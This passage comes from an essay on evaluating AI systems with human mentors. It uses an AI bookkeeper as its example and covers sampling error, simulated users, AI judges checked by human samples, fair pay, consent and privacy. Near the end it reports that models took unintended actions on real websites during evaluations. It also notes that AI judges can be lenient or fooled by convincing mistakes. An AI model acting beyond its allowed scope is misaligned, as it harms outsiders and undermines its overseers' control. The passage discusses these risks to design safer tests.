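If each mentor worked with only one system, *b*ₘ would no longer cancel. Suppose *b*ₘ has a standard deviation of 0.4, ten mentors each have two sessions with one system, and ten others each have two sessions with the other. The standard error is then 0.27, about the same as with four mentors who try both. An evaluator might still choose this plan if working with the first system would change how mentors treat the second.

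One session per system has a drawback, too. The evaluator can't tell whether a surprising score came from a mismatch or from a bad day, so a few mentors should repeat their sessions. New mentors also cost money to find and train. If *F* is the cost of adding a mentor and *P* is the cost of one session with each system, the most efficient number of sessions per system is about

*n* = (*R*/*I*) × √(*F*/*P*)

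If recruiting and training a mentor takes 4 hours and a pair of sessions also takes 4, the formula gives 1.7 sessions per mentor, and two are slightly better than one. If recruiting and training takes 40 hours, it gives 5.3. When good mentors are very scarce, an evaluator may therefore manage only four mentors with five sessions each, but should then report the wide margin of error.

The model also applies to teachers at the student stage. To find out how a system learns from people in general, the evaluator needs many people to teach separate copies of it, no matter how many exam questions each copy answers.

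### Simulated users

A simulated user is software that plays the part of the human. It can teach the same lesson to a thousand copies of a system without tiring or learning from experience. This would solve most of the problems above if the software behaved enough like a person. The idea is older than language models. Steinfeld and colleagues describe an adaptive stock-trading program that researchers tested in 2003 with 12 people and 200 simulated users, and the RADAR team trained its own system through a period of simulated use.

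Language models make much richer simulations possible, such as the artificial user in *SWE-Together*. These simulations work well for comparing how agents respond to the same kind of user. But the simulated user's goals come from the records of a finished session, whereas a real mentor often changes their mind after seeing a draft.

Adding more simulated users doesn't correct an error they all share. Suppose they are all more patient than real mentors, and this favours a talkative AI bookkeeper over a quiet one by 0.3 points. With 10,000 simulated mentors, the random error almost disappears, but the result is still wrong by 0.3 points. The plan with twenty human mentors has a typical error of 0.18 points.

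The evaluator can check for such a bias by running a small part of the test with both real and simulated mentors and seeing whether they find the same difference between the systems. The mentors' messages don't need to sound alike, because a simulation can sound stilted and still rank systems correctly. A simulation that sounds very human can still accept bad work that a bookkeeper would reject.

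### AI judges

AI judges replace the people who mark the work. They are cheap and can mark everything soon after it is finished. They can also err consistently in one direction, like the lenient automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built for the Remote Labor Index. Such a judge might help a developer choose between two versions of a system, but its marks can't show whether either is ready to work alone. Newer systems may also make more convincing mistakes, so a judge that agreed with people last year can fail this year.

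A better approach is to have an AI judge mark everything and people mark a random sample. In an invented example, an AI judge accepts 600 of 1,000 sets of accounts, and accountants check a random 100 of the 1,000. The AI judge accepted 60 of these 100. The accountants accept only 48, because they reject 14 that it accepted and accept 2 that it rejected. The evaluator subtracts this difference of 12 percentage points from the AI judge's overall rate of 60% and estimates that 48% of all the accounts are acceptable.

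The accountants' verdicts alone would give the same estimate with a standard error of 5 points. Combining them with the AI judge's marks reduces it to about 3.8, the same reduction as having the accountants check about 70 more sets of accounts. The gain is useful but modest, and it shrinks as the AI judge and the accountants disagree more often. The evaluator also has to repeat the human check for each new system, since the correction for one may be wrong for the next.

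Agreement with human judges isn't enough if the humans are judging the wrong thing. The expert tutors in *StudentBench* undervalued some of the AI tutors, and an AI judge that copied them perfectly would do the same. The 100 accountants' checks are worth paying for only if the accountants can recognise good bookkeeping.

### Cost, consent and fair pay

The 95 people in RADAR's main comparison each spent three hours on the study, 285 hours in all, including training and surveys. The researchers also had to allow for people who dropped out and software that crashed. Undergraduate English students wrote the e-mails, and the team built an entire conference to go with them. An apprenticeship takes more of people's time because it lasts longer. If twenty mentors spend half an hour a week on each of two AI bookkeepers for six months, they need 520 hours, not counting the time to mark the accounts.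 The time required is the best argument for the I-athlon's automated tests, at least for abilities that software can check.

Paying participants less is a bad way to save money. It is unfair to the people whose skill the test depends on, and it can distort the results because those with better-paid work are the most likely to refuse. METR had to consider this possibility after it cut the hourly rate in its second trial with software developers. A fair rate for a bookkeeper would be at least their normal wage, with pay for time spent training, waiting and correcting the system's mistakes.

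RADAR's volunteers were paid for every half hour and could leave early. They could also earn up to $20 more for reaching certain goals, including $12 for a good schedule. Bonuses encourage people to take the job seriously but also influence which tasks they do first. The evaluator should therefore offer every group the same bonuses and publish them with the results.

Consent is more complicated in a workplace than in a laboratory. A bookkeeper whose employer wants to take part may not feel free to refuse, especially if the test could show that the shop no longer needs a bookkeeper. An independent person should ask for consent, and the employer should not see who declined or how individual mentors scored. People can also agree to blinding in advance if the evaluator tells them they won't know which system they have until the study ends.

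RADAR's researchers gave data only to people who had completed training in research ethics, and they let only a small group see material that revealed a volunteer's identity. Recordings of an apprenticeship need at least as much care, because six months of conversation will probably include a mentor's mistakes and complaints about colleagues.

Refusals and exclusions can bias the results. RADAR's experimenters reasonably removed people who fell asleep or deliberately disrupted the test. But when someone's English seemed weak, an outside evaluator looked at their results before deciding whether to keep them. It would be safer to set the exclusion rules in advance and apply them before anyone sees the scores.

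### Protecting people outside the test

Suppliers, customers and employees who appear in the shop's accounts haven't agreed to take part in the evaluation. The RADAR team looked for a collection of real e-mails about planning a conference but gave up, partly because of privacy. In earlier attempts, removing names and other identifying details had not hidden people's identities well enough. A shop's books contain bank details and wages, so an evaluator should use invented or carefully altered accounts wherever they would work as well as real ones.

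Besides exposing private information, a system that can act may pay the wrong supplier or send a customer an insulting letter. RADAR's designers gave it a good deal of freedom in how it helped its user but barred it from taking actions that other people would see, according to Faulring, Mohnkern and colleagues (2009), in *The Design and Evaluation of User Interfaces*. A similar rule would let an AI bookkeeper prepare payments and draft letters, while a person sent them. However, the evaluator would learn less about how the system behaves when its actions take effect immediately.

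Tests outside real workplaces also carry this danger, because a system with a working connection to the outside world can affect strangers even when the test's designers regard it as an exercise. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after its models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

Simulation can't fully replace real use. Yorke-Smith argues that researchers have to test a system in real use when a controlled setting can't reproduce what affects how people behave, and warns that this greatly increases development costs.

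The evaluator can limit the risk by moving gradually towards real work. The AI bookkeeper could start with copies of old accounts and then work beside the human bookkeeper on current ones, without the power to change them. If it did well, the owner could let it pay a few regular suppliers up to a small limit, and tell those suppliers whom to call about a mistake. The owner would need a way to stop the AI at once, and the study's budget should cover any losses to outsiders. The evaluator should also decide beforehand what kinds of incident would end the trial, because after months of work everyone will have reasons to continue.
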